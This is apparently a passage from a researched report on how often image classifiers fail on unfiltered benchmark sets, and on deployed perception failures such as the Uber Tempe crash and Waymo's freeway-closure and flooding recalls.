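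ImageNet-A changed the mix far more than that. It excludes every picture that the filter models got right, so it has no easy pictures on which to measure R(h). It also caps the common confusions and keeps only the clearest photographs, which were picked by hand. Reweighting the published scores therefore can't recover a model's accuracy on the original pool. A future filtered set could avoid this if it were published with a random sample of the discarded pictures and the count at each stage.

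### The filter also discards real failures

Hendrycks and colleagues published the dragonfly counts that let readers see how selective ImageNet-A is, and they never presented the dataset as a measure of how often classifiers fail. Failures look more common than they are when people quote the accuracy without those counts.

The rules on crops and confidence also exclude many genuine mistakes. A classifier in ordinary use often sees only one crop, and it can get that crop wrong even if the filter removed the picture because a network got another crop right. The filter networks also had an easier task, because they could choose only among the 200 selected classes. If either network picked the right class from this shorter list, the filter removed the picture, even if an ordinary ResNet-50 would have assigned it to one of the other 800 classes. Unless wrong labels are very common in the pool,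 an ordinary ResNet-50 probably mislabels more than 11% of those 81,413 dragonfly photographs. Many of these extra mistakes would be mild, such as confusing a dragonfly with a similar insect.

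## How often do models fail on images nobody filtered?

To estimate how often models fail, researchers need images that were chosen without using a model's mistakes. On such sets, even the largest Perception Encoder disagrees with the labels on 12% to 59% of images, depending on the set. Many of these disagreements are labeling errors or mild confusions. For ImageNet, a panel reviewed every apparent mistake by one leading 2022 model and the new ones by another. The models made obvious errors on roughly 5 to 9 images in a thousand.

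### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to create ImageNet's test images. They downloaded Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and had crowd workers select those that showed a given class. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

Models typically scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test pictures than on the old ones. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of competition had tuned models to the old pictures, newer models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from more tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that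 the new pictures were slightly harder.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* measured how clearly an image showed its class by selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who said the image showed that class. ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original ImageNet images on this measure. The paper also introduced two easier test sets drawn from the same Flickr pool.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy, in points |
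|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels. The failure rate on correctly labelled Flickr photographs can therefore change by 14 points depending only on how clear a picture must be to enter the test set.

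Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed. Only about ten workers judged each Flickr picture, so some unclear pictures got high scores by luck. Because the Flickr pool contained many more unclear pictures than ImageNet, a high score was more likely to be luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the selection frequencies s in the finished set follow the mixture

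n/(n + a) · p₁(s) + a/(n + a) · p_F(s),

where n is the number of workers per picture, p₁ is the distribution in the original ImageNet, p_F is the distribution in the Flickr pool, and a depends on the shape of the two distributions. With a = 4, the value in one of their illustrations, ten workers give a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would raise the first share to 91%.

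They then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set was less clear after all. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the original on the new measurements cut the average accuracy drop by about half, from 11.7 points to 5.7. Judgments from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, so they used a statistical model that allows for the noise and estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Unlike the reweighting, this estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

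ResNet-152 disagrees with a third of the labels in ImageNetV2, and the correction doesn't change that. But many of the extra failures are on pictures that people also found less clear, so they are weaker evidence that models fail on easy pictures.

### Household objects in unusual positions

People rarely post photographs of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. To avoid this kind of bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid crowd workers to photograph objects at home. A phone app assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations. It showed the rotation with an animated box and gave no example photographs, because examples might have steered workers towards typical-looking objects.

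The workers sent 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. Checkers removed a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so pictures that are hard for people stayed in. The researchers based one rule on model performance, discarding photographs of a screen (about 23% of submissions) because models classify them very easily. These photographs didn't show a real object in a room, so removing them hardly counts as filtering for failures.

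Six well-known classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the 113 classes the two sets share. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the researchers as finding gaps of 15% depending on background, 20% on rotation and 15% on viewpoint.

These failure rates don't apply to an ordinary home, where chairs are mostly upright and in the expected room. But ObjectNet is easier than everyday scenes in one respect, because the objects are mostly centred and little blocks the view.

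*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises Barbu and colleagues for running classifiers on whole cluttered scenes rather than on the labelled object alone. Under this scoring, a classifier that correctly names the table under a teapot would count as wrong. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) adds boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes, and notes that ImageNet scenes often have one isolated object while ObjectNet's have several. The criticism of the scoring is fair, but it also applies to ImageNet, where a third of the pictures have more than one valid label. Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 labels (2.3%) are wrong, using the same doubtful method as for ImageNet-A.

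These problems probably don't explain most of the older classifiers' failures. The largest Perception Encoder, a newer model, scores 88.2% on the shared classes, which means that most of those pictures have a usable label. Its accuracy falls to 79.0% when it has to handle all 313 classes, according to Bolya and colleagues.

### Which mistakes are real, and which are obvious?

Vasudevan and colleagues' panel threw out 44% of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNet and rated 40.7% of the rest as major, or obviously wrong. The proportions were similar for a second model and a second set of images. Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, made 198 apparent mistakes on ImageNet that the panel had not yet judged, and the panel found that 92 of them were correct answers or involved a faulty label. Including mistakes confirmed in the earlier review, Greedy Soups made 249, of which the panel rated 35.7%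 as major. The panel also reviewed 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, threw out 47, and rated 41.5% of the other 53 as major.

In one major mistake, ViT-3B labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". A typical minor mistake was confusing two similar breeds of large white dog. Most of the model's real mistakes were confusions between similar things, but the panel attributed 13.8% to misleading associations. The model seems to have made one such mistake when it took a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. The ten most similar pictures the researchers could find all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

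On 1,000 pictures, the best human labeller in an earlier study scored 97.4%, compared with 97.8% for ViT-3B and 98.6% for Greedy Soups. The person trailed the models mainly on animals and other organisms, and did slightly better than both on objects. A model can therefore beat an expert on overall accuracy and still make mistakes that would be obvious to anyone who knows the classes.

### ImageNet with corrected labels

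In 2026, Volkov and colleagues released new labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Seven trained annotators marked the objects that stand out at first glance in each picture. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong. In 8.3% of the pictures, the original label names something other than what the annotators found, such as "pier" for a suspension bridge. Another 3.8% contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of all pictures have several valid labels.

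The table gives accuracy in percent and excludes pictures with no valid class. The last column covers only pictures with one valid label that is the same in both versions.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | One label, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 78.9 |

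EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, scores hardly any better when those labels are corrected. Judging by the published figures, about two thirds of its remaining mistakes are on images whose old and new labels conflict, although these make up less than a tenth of all the images. Its error rate on the other images is about 3.2%. It presumably learned some of the original labelling habits in training.

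GPT-5.4's measured error rate of 22% is far higher, but the model probably misrecognises the object less often than that, because some of the gap may come from matching its worded answers to class names. Kisel and colleagues found that the test procedure can greatly change a model's score. On 625 relabelled classes, LLaVA-OneVision scored 70.6% when it could describe the picture freely and 52.8% when it had to choose from the full list of class names.

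The corrected labels aren't final either. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with those labels. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to their own, about half the time.

### Obvious errors per thousand photographs

A major mistake is close to what this field calls a natural adversarial example, so the panel's results can give a rough estimate of how common such examples are. The published accuracies imply the scored set had about 18,000 pictures, since ViT-3B's 378 confirmed mistakes made up 2.1% of it. The table shows failures per thousand pictures under increasingly strict definitions of failure.

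| What counts as a failure | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer other than the single original label | 105 | 91 |
| An answer outside the list of acceptable labels | 37 | 19 |
| The same, after the panel reviewed the model's answers | 21 | 14 |
| A major mistake | 9 | 5 |

The first row uses all 50,000 validation images. In the second row, Greedy Soups benefits from labels the panel had already added while reviewing ViT-3B.

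Strong classifiers of 2022 make an estimated 5 to 9 obvious errors per thousand images. A rough check using EVA-02 gives a similar figure. EVA-02 misclassifies 3.2% of pictures with undisputed labels. If about a quarter of those errors are major, as was true of the two reviewed models' apparent mistakes, it makes seven or eight obvious errors per thousand such pictures.

Vasudevan and colleagues found 68 pictures, nearly 4 in a thousand, on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. ResNet-50, an older network, did much worse than these models, giving an unacceptable answer on 15.2% of the pictures. If the same share of its mistakes were major as for the stronger models, it would make 54 to 62 major mistakes per thousand pictures. The panel didn't rate ResNet-50's mistakes, so this is a guess, though the researchers found no evidence that better models fix major mistakes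 first.

The estimate assumes that ImageNet's pictures resemble those a model will process in ordinary use. ImageNet's are probably clearer, because it kept only pictures that most annotators agreed on, so a model would probably make obvious errors more often in ordinary use. The estimate also depends on the judgement of five reviewers, who might have separated major errors from minor ones differently. It misses errors where the model's answer matched a wrong label, because the reviewers checked only answers that differed from ImageNet's labels.

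Both models had also trained on ImageNet's classes, and 1.6% of the validation pictures had exact copies in the training set. Removing the copies and retraining ViT-3B lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to 97.4%, so the copies matter less than the choice of pictures. Chance could shift the results by only about 0.1 percentage points either way.

### The worst of twenty frames

A video of an object contains many frames that a model can misclassify. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured such failures in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, using two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. They picked one frame at random from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames, or about 0.3 seconds, on either side. Four annotators then removed neighbouring frames that were mislabelled or looked noticeably different from the chosen frame.

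The ordinary score uses only the randomly chosen frame. The stricter score counts a video as correct only if the model is right on every frame in the group:

strict accuracy = share of videos with f(b) = y for all frames b in the group.

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on video frames scored 84.8% on the ordinary measure and 70.2% on the strict one. So in about 15% of the videos, it recognised the object in the chosen frame but failed on a nearly identical one. On YTBB-Robust, the same kind of network scored 92.9% on the ordinary measure and 84.7% on the strict one. Object detectors had the problem too. One correctly identified a fox in one frame but called it a sheep in a nearby one.

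Taking the worst of many frames can only raise the failure rate. If a model fails on each frame with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in m frames is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If errors were independent across frames, a model that gets 15.2% of frames wrong would get at least one frame wrong in 97% of 21-frame sets. The measured rate was 29.8%, because a model that gets one frame wrong tends to get the next one wrong as well. If the frames in each set always failed together, the rate would have been 15.2%.

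Keren Gu and colleagues used a less strict score on similar videos and found a drop of only about 3 points for the best classifiers. Shankar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scoring. Visible changes between frames explain little of the drop Shankar and colleagues measured, since the annotators' review reduced it only from 16.2 points to 14.4 for ResNet-152.

The right score depends on how the system uses its answers. The strict score suits a device that acts on any single frame, or cases where an attacker can choose the frame. It understates the reliability of software that combines its answers over a second or two.

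### Why no single rate exists

The same model can have very different failure rates on different image collections. The table gives the share of images on which the largest Perception Encoder disagreed with the label, based on zero-shot accuracies that Bolya and colleagues report. These shares include any disagreements caused by wrong labels.

| Pictures | Disagreement with the label (%) |
|---|---|
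| ObjectNet, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | 11.8 |
| ImageNet | 14.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 19.8 |
| ObjectNet, all 313 classes | 21.0 |
| Dollar Street (household items from homes around the world) | 37.7 |
| iNaturalist 2017 (plant and animal species) | 58.9 |

In the two ObjectNet rows, adding 200 kinds of household object to the class list nearly doubles the failure rate. The iNaturalist figure is high partly because most people also find it hard to tell similar species apart, so few of those failures may be natural adversarial examples. The Dollar Street failures are more worrying because the images show everyday things, but without a review like the panel's, it is unknown how many of them are obvious mistakes.

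The failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet pictures so that each crop contained exactly one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy was 91.4% on whole pictures, where naming any one of several objects counts as correct, but 77.8% on the crops. For driving software, people want to know how many failures to expect per mile, rather than per picture or object.

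## Which ordinary scenes have fooled deployed systems?

Driving software has failed to react to a lorry crossing a highway, labelled a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, and taken the moon for a yellow traffic light. A school security system has flagged a packet of crisps as a gun. In these cases the software misperceived the scene, as it does with a natural adversarial example. In several other well-known incidents, the software detected what was there but mispredicted its movement or made a bad decision. Both kinds of failure may have contributed when Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026.

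The most reliable accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents and can examine the data a car recorded. Recall filings are weaker evidence because the manufacturer supplies the explanation, even though the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes them.

### From sensors to brakes

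An image classifier's work ends when it produces a label. A driving system has to turn what it detects into steering and braking, and it does so in steps. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes these steps for a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car:

- Sensing: eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collected data from all around the car.
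- Detection: the software combined the data and picked out objects.
- Classification: it labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.
- Tracking: it followed each object over time and calculated its speed and heading.
- Prediction: it worked out where each object might go, using the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane.
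- Planning: if a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

An early mistake can affect every later step. If the software labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, it may predict that she will travel along the lane and fail to brake. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps, which makes it harder to tell where a failure began.

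### When is a failure a misperception?

A misperception is a failure to detect, classify or track what is in front of the sensors. An investigator can test for one by comparing the software's description of the scene at a given moment with what was really there. If the description leaves out an object, or gives it the wrong label, position or speed, that is a misperception. If the description is right but the object then moves differently from the software's forecast, the fault is in prediction. If the forecast was also right and the car still did the wrong thing, the fault is in planning.

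It also helps to ask whether the system would have acted differently if it had recognised the scene correctly. A car with no rule for stopping at deep water will drive into it even if it recognises the water.

A misperception resembles a natural adversarial example only if nobody altered the scene and a person would have recognized what was in it easily. An error made in fog that also blinds human drivers doesn't qualify.

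This test requires a record of what the software detected. Without one, investigators have to infer the cause from the car's behaviour, which is often ambiguous. If a car hits an object without braking, its software may have failed to detect the object, or may have detected it and classified it as harmless.

### A lorry crossing the highway

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. Tesla's Autopilot was steering the car and holding its speed at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof, and the driver died.

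The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that investigators found no sign in the car's data that the software had identified the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Autopilot didn't slow the car, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. The lorry was easy for a person to see, and the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to notice each other.

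Tesla said afterwards that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. If that is correct, the failure would closely resemble the errors on ImageNet-A, with colour and background hiding an object that people can see. But this cause is only inferred. The images investigators recovered from the car did not show the crash, and a witness said that sun glare was not a problem. Electronic Design notes that the NTSB does not speculate about why the car failed to detect the lorry.

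The NTSB report supports a simpler explanation, that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. The collision software looked for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could also brake for an object it could not classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path, although the Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions. None of the manufacturers and suppliers NHTSA surveyed said their emergency braking was then designed for crossing vehicles.

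The crash therefore involved a misperception, but the trailer's colour may have had little to do with it, because the system had trouble with a whole category of scene.

NHTSA closed its own investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), without identifying a defect. The driver in Williston had touched the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes on Autopilot. Tesla's software update of September 2016 made the car warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel and switch off automatic steering after three warnings. These changes could make drivers more attentive, but they would not help the software detect a crossing lorry.

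In October 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, into Tesla's more advanced software, Full Self-Driving. It followed four reported crashes in poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency is examining whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond properly. The failure may begin with the camera, which may record too little for any program to work with when it faces a low sun. Such a crash resembles a natural adversarial example only if an attentive driver would still have seen the obstacle.

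### The moon and a packet of crisps

Software can also detect an object that isn't there. In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video in which the car's screen repeatedly showed a yellow traffic light where the moon hung low over the road. The owner said the car kept trying to slow down. The video is good evidence of a misperception, since the screen displays what the software has detected. The cause is inferred from the moon's appearance as a small yellow disc at about the height of a traffic light. A human driver would notice that the moon had no pole and never got closer, but a network that relied on colour and shape could easily confuse it with a traffic light.

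The moon case is probably the closest match to a natural adversarial example among the driving cases. Nobody had altered the scene, any adult would have recognised the moon, and the software gave it a specific wrong label. The case also shows that a harmless object can cause a dangerous error, because a car that slows for no reason on a fast road may be hit from behind.

On 20 October 2025, a student was outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, holding an empty Doritos packet. The school's Omnilert software, which searches security camera images for guns, flagged the packet as a possible weapon. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student before finding the packet.

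The school district's safety staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it before the police came. The principal apparently didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who requested support. Omnilert expressed regret but said that the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to pass possible threats to people for review. Local politicians called for a review of how schools use the system.

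Omnilert's defence is reasonable with respect to the software's role, since a detector that must never miss a gun will raise some false alarms, but the software still reported a gun that wasn't there. The staff's decision is evidence that people could tell from the alert that there was no gun, so this error meets the human part of the definition. The police response, however, resulted from a communication failure.

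### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of a driving system misperceiving a scene. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB obtained a record of how the software labelled her from the moment it first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted |
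|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

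Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. It then could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last second and a half.

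The car had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and travelling at just under 45 mph. Uber capped the deceleration from automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within the limits. The brakes would have needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds just to reach the maximum permitted deceleration. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. After that second, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a collision. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB gave her inattention as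 the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

The crash therefore combined a misperception with bad decisions about braking. The misperception may have been like those on ImageNet-A, since a person would have found the scene manageable. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and Uber's operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

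The wrong labels had a different cause. The NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalking. According to an NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston, the software could apply the label "pedestrian" only near a crosswalk. If so, the software could not have labelled her correctly, and the case is closer to the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O than to the dragonfly labelled "banana". The rule may have been less strict, since the main report also describes how the software might predict the path of someone away from a crosswalk whom it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

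The switching between labels is more familiar, since Shankar and colleagues found similar instability in classifiers tested on video. Uber's software made the switching more harmful because it disregarded the pedestrian's earlier movement each time her label changed.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, let the brakes build up force four times as fast, and put a second operator in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show how much a correct label alone would have helped, because Uber had also changed how the software predicts movement.

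Uber also stopped disabling the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulation, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results don't show how reliably they would have recognised her at night.

### Recognising a vehicle and mispredicting its movement

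On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, which had two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one from the car's sensors. When the bus slowed down, the software wrongly predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it, so the car braked too late.

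A Cruise car hit a bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries. Cruise updated the software in all 300 affected vehicles two days later.

According to Cruise, the software correctly identified the bus as articulated, and this contributed to the crash. A simpler program that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle might have braked in time, because that section was visibly slowing down. The case is borderline because the software was also wrong about what the front section was doing at that moment. But the crash is better described as a prediction failure, since the front section was out of sight and the software had inferred its movement rather than misread sensor data.

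Later that year, on 11 December, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, and the pickup was at an angle behind it, partly in the robotaxi's lane. The Independent reports that a second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later.

In its recall letter, NHTSA (2024) says the software could "inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle". Waymo had already fixed the problem with a release on 20 December 2023, and the recall covered 444 driving systems. The software may have predicted that the pickup would drive in the direction it was pointing, or that it would follow its own course instead of the tow truck's. This is an inference, as Waymo did not report a cause on the recall form.

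It is also uncertain whether only the prediction was wrong. The software may have located the pickup correctly and identified it as under tow. If it instead treated the pickup as driving under its own power, it also misclassified the scene. The incident would then have much in common with a natural adversarial example, because a person would recognise a towed vehicle at a glance.

The second collision also shows how robotaxis running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until the company updates them, whereas after one human driver misjudges an odd scene, the next will probably handle it better.

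### Detecting the hazard and driving on

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems.

This is the clearest example of correct perception followed by a bad decision. The depth of flood water is hard to judge, even for people, but the software had already detected that the road might be impassable, and a cautious driver would have stopped at that point.

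Waymo's first remedy was to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It did this by changing its maps and weather controls rather than by trying to improve perception. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

An earlier recall concerned school buses, for which US drivers generally have to stop while the red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off before its lights went out or its stop arm folded away. Their initial response suggests that the software had recognised the bus. It may then have lost track of the lights, but a faulty rule about when to proceed seems more likely. Waymo corrected the problem with a software update.

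Better image recognition would not prevent incidents in which a robotaxi passes a school bus, though readers of a news report could easily assume that the car had failed to notice the bus. Counting such incidents as misperceptions would exaggerate how often driving software makes the kind of error found in ImageNet-A.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures at freeway closures are harder to classify. Its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones on 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

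In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, which describes a misperception. For the Bay Area, it says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Giving too much priority to avoiding hazards is a bad decision rather than a misperception, because a car could identify a closed lane and still enter it to get away from another vehicle.

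A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. This description fits either explanation, since a passenger can't tell what the car's software has detected.

Cones also require a system to recognize what objects mean as a group, which image benchmarks rarely test. A system could detect and label every cone correctly and still miss that together they close a lane. The closure is obvious to a person, and missing it would count as misperceiving the scene.

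Waymo's software fix was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, with Waymo cars involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to new recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

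That last date suggests that the update had not solved the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) instead says that three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, the day before the update. The date in the recall documents is probably more reliable for the incidents they describe, since Waymo has the cars' records.

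In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder of Highway 280 as it tried to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had been offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

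On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One, NHTSA number 26E-086, concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers describes the cars as failing to stay stopped for the officers' signals, which suggests that at least some had responded at first. It is unclear whether they then misread a gesture or applied the wrong rule. Waymo had corrected the fault in software before it filed the recall.

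Wilkins quotes a description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting the California regulator but linking to the NHTSA filing. This wording suggests misperception more strongly than the "and/or" in the June recall did, but it still combines recognition with avoidance. Waymo could clarify which failed by publishing, for each incident, whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car entered it.

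## How frequent are such failures on the road?

No public source gives the number of misperceptions per mile for any driving system. Crash rates are available for Waymo, whose robotaxis had about 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles up to June 2026. That figure includes crashes from every cause and excludes misperceptions that hurt nobody.

A failure rate is a count of failures divided by an exposure, such as miles driven. Calculating one requires a definition of failure, a complete count of the events that meet it, and a record of how much driving produced them. The definition alone can change the rate greatly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo recordings in which eight cameras each take ten pictures a second. At 30 mph, a car would collect 9,600 pictures per mile. If its software made 5 to 9 obvious errors per thousand pictures, as strong classifiers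 did on ImageNet, it would make 48 to 86 errors per mile. This isn't a forecast, because driving software has fewer classes to choose from, compares successive pictures and often has lidar or radar as well. But it shows that error rates per picture can't be used as failure rates per mile.

### Crash reports to the regulator

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. It covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash.

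For Level 2 cars, companies have to report a crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and some that caused less. Both rules require a physical impact, so a car that brakes for the moon without a collision generates no report. Neither do the 11 entries into closed freeway lanes in Waymo's November 2026 recall, since the company says none led to a collision (Rivers describes the filing).

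The reports also don't include enough information to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. The maker of a Level 2 car may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, while a company whose vehicles send it good data knows almost at once and can look more dangerous because its records are more complete. Comparisons over time can mislead too, because NHTSA introduced the damage threshold for minor crashes in June 2025. Readers would mostly depend on the written narrative to find out whether a misperception was involved, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential.

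The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of vehicles with automation engaged. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% were probably serious enough for a police report. Because mileage data were missing, the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, whose cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million.

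### Waymo's own figures

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, along with identifiers that let outsiders match its crashes to NHTSA's reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
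| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

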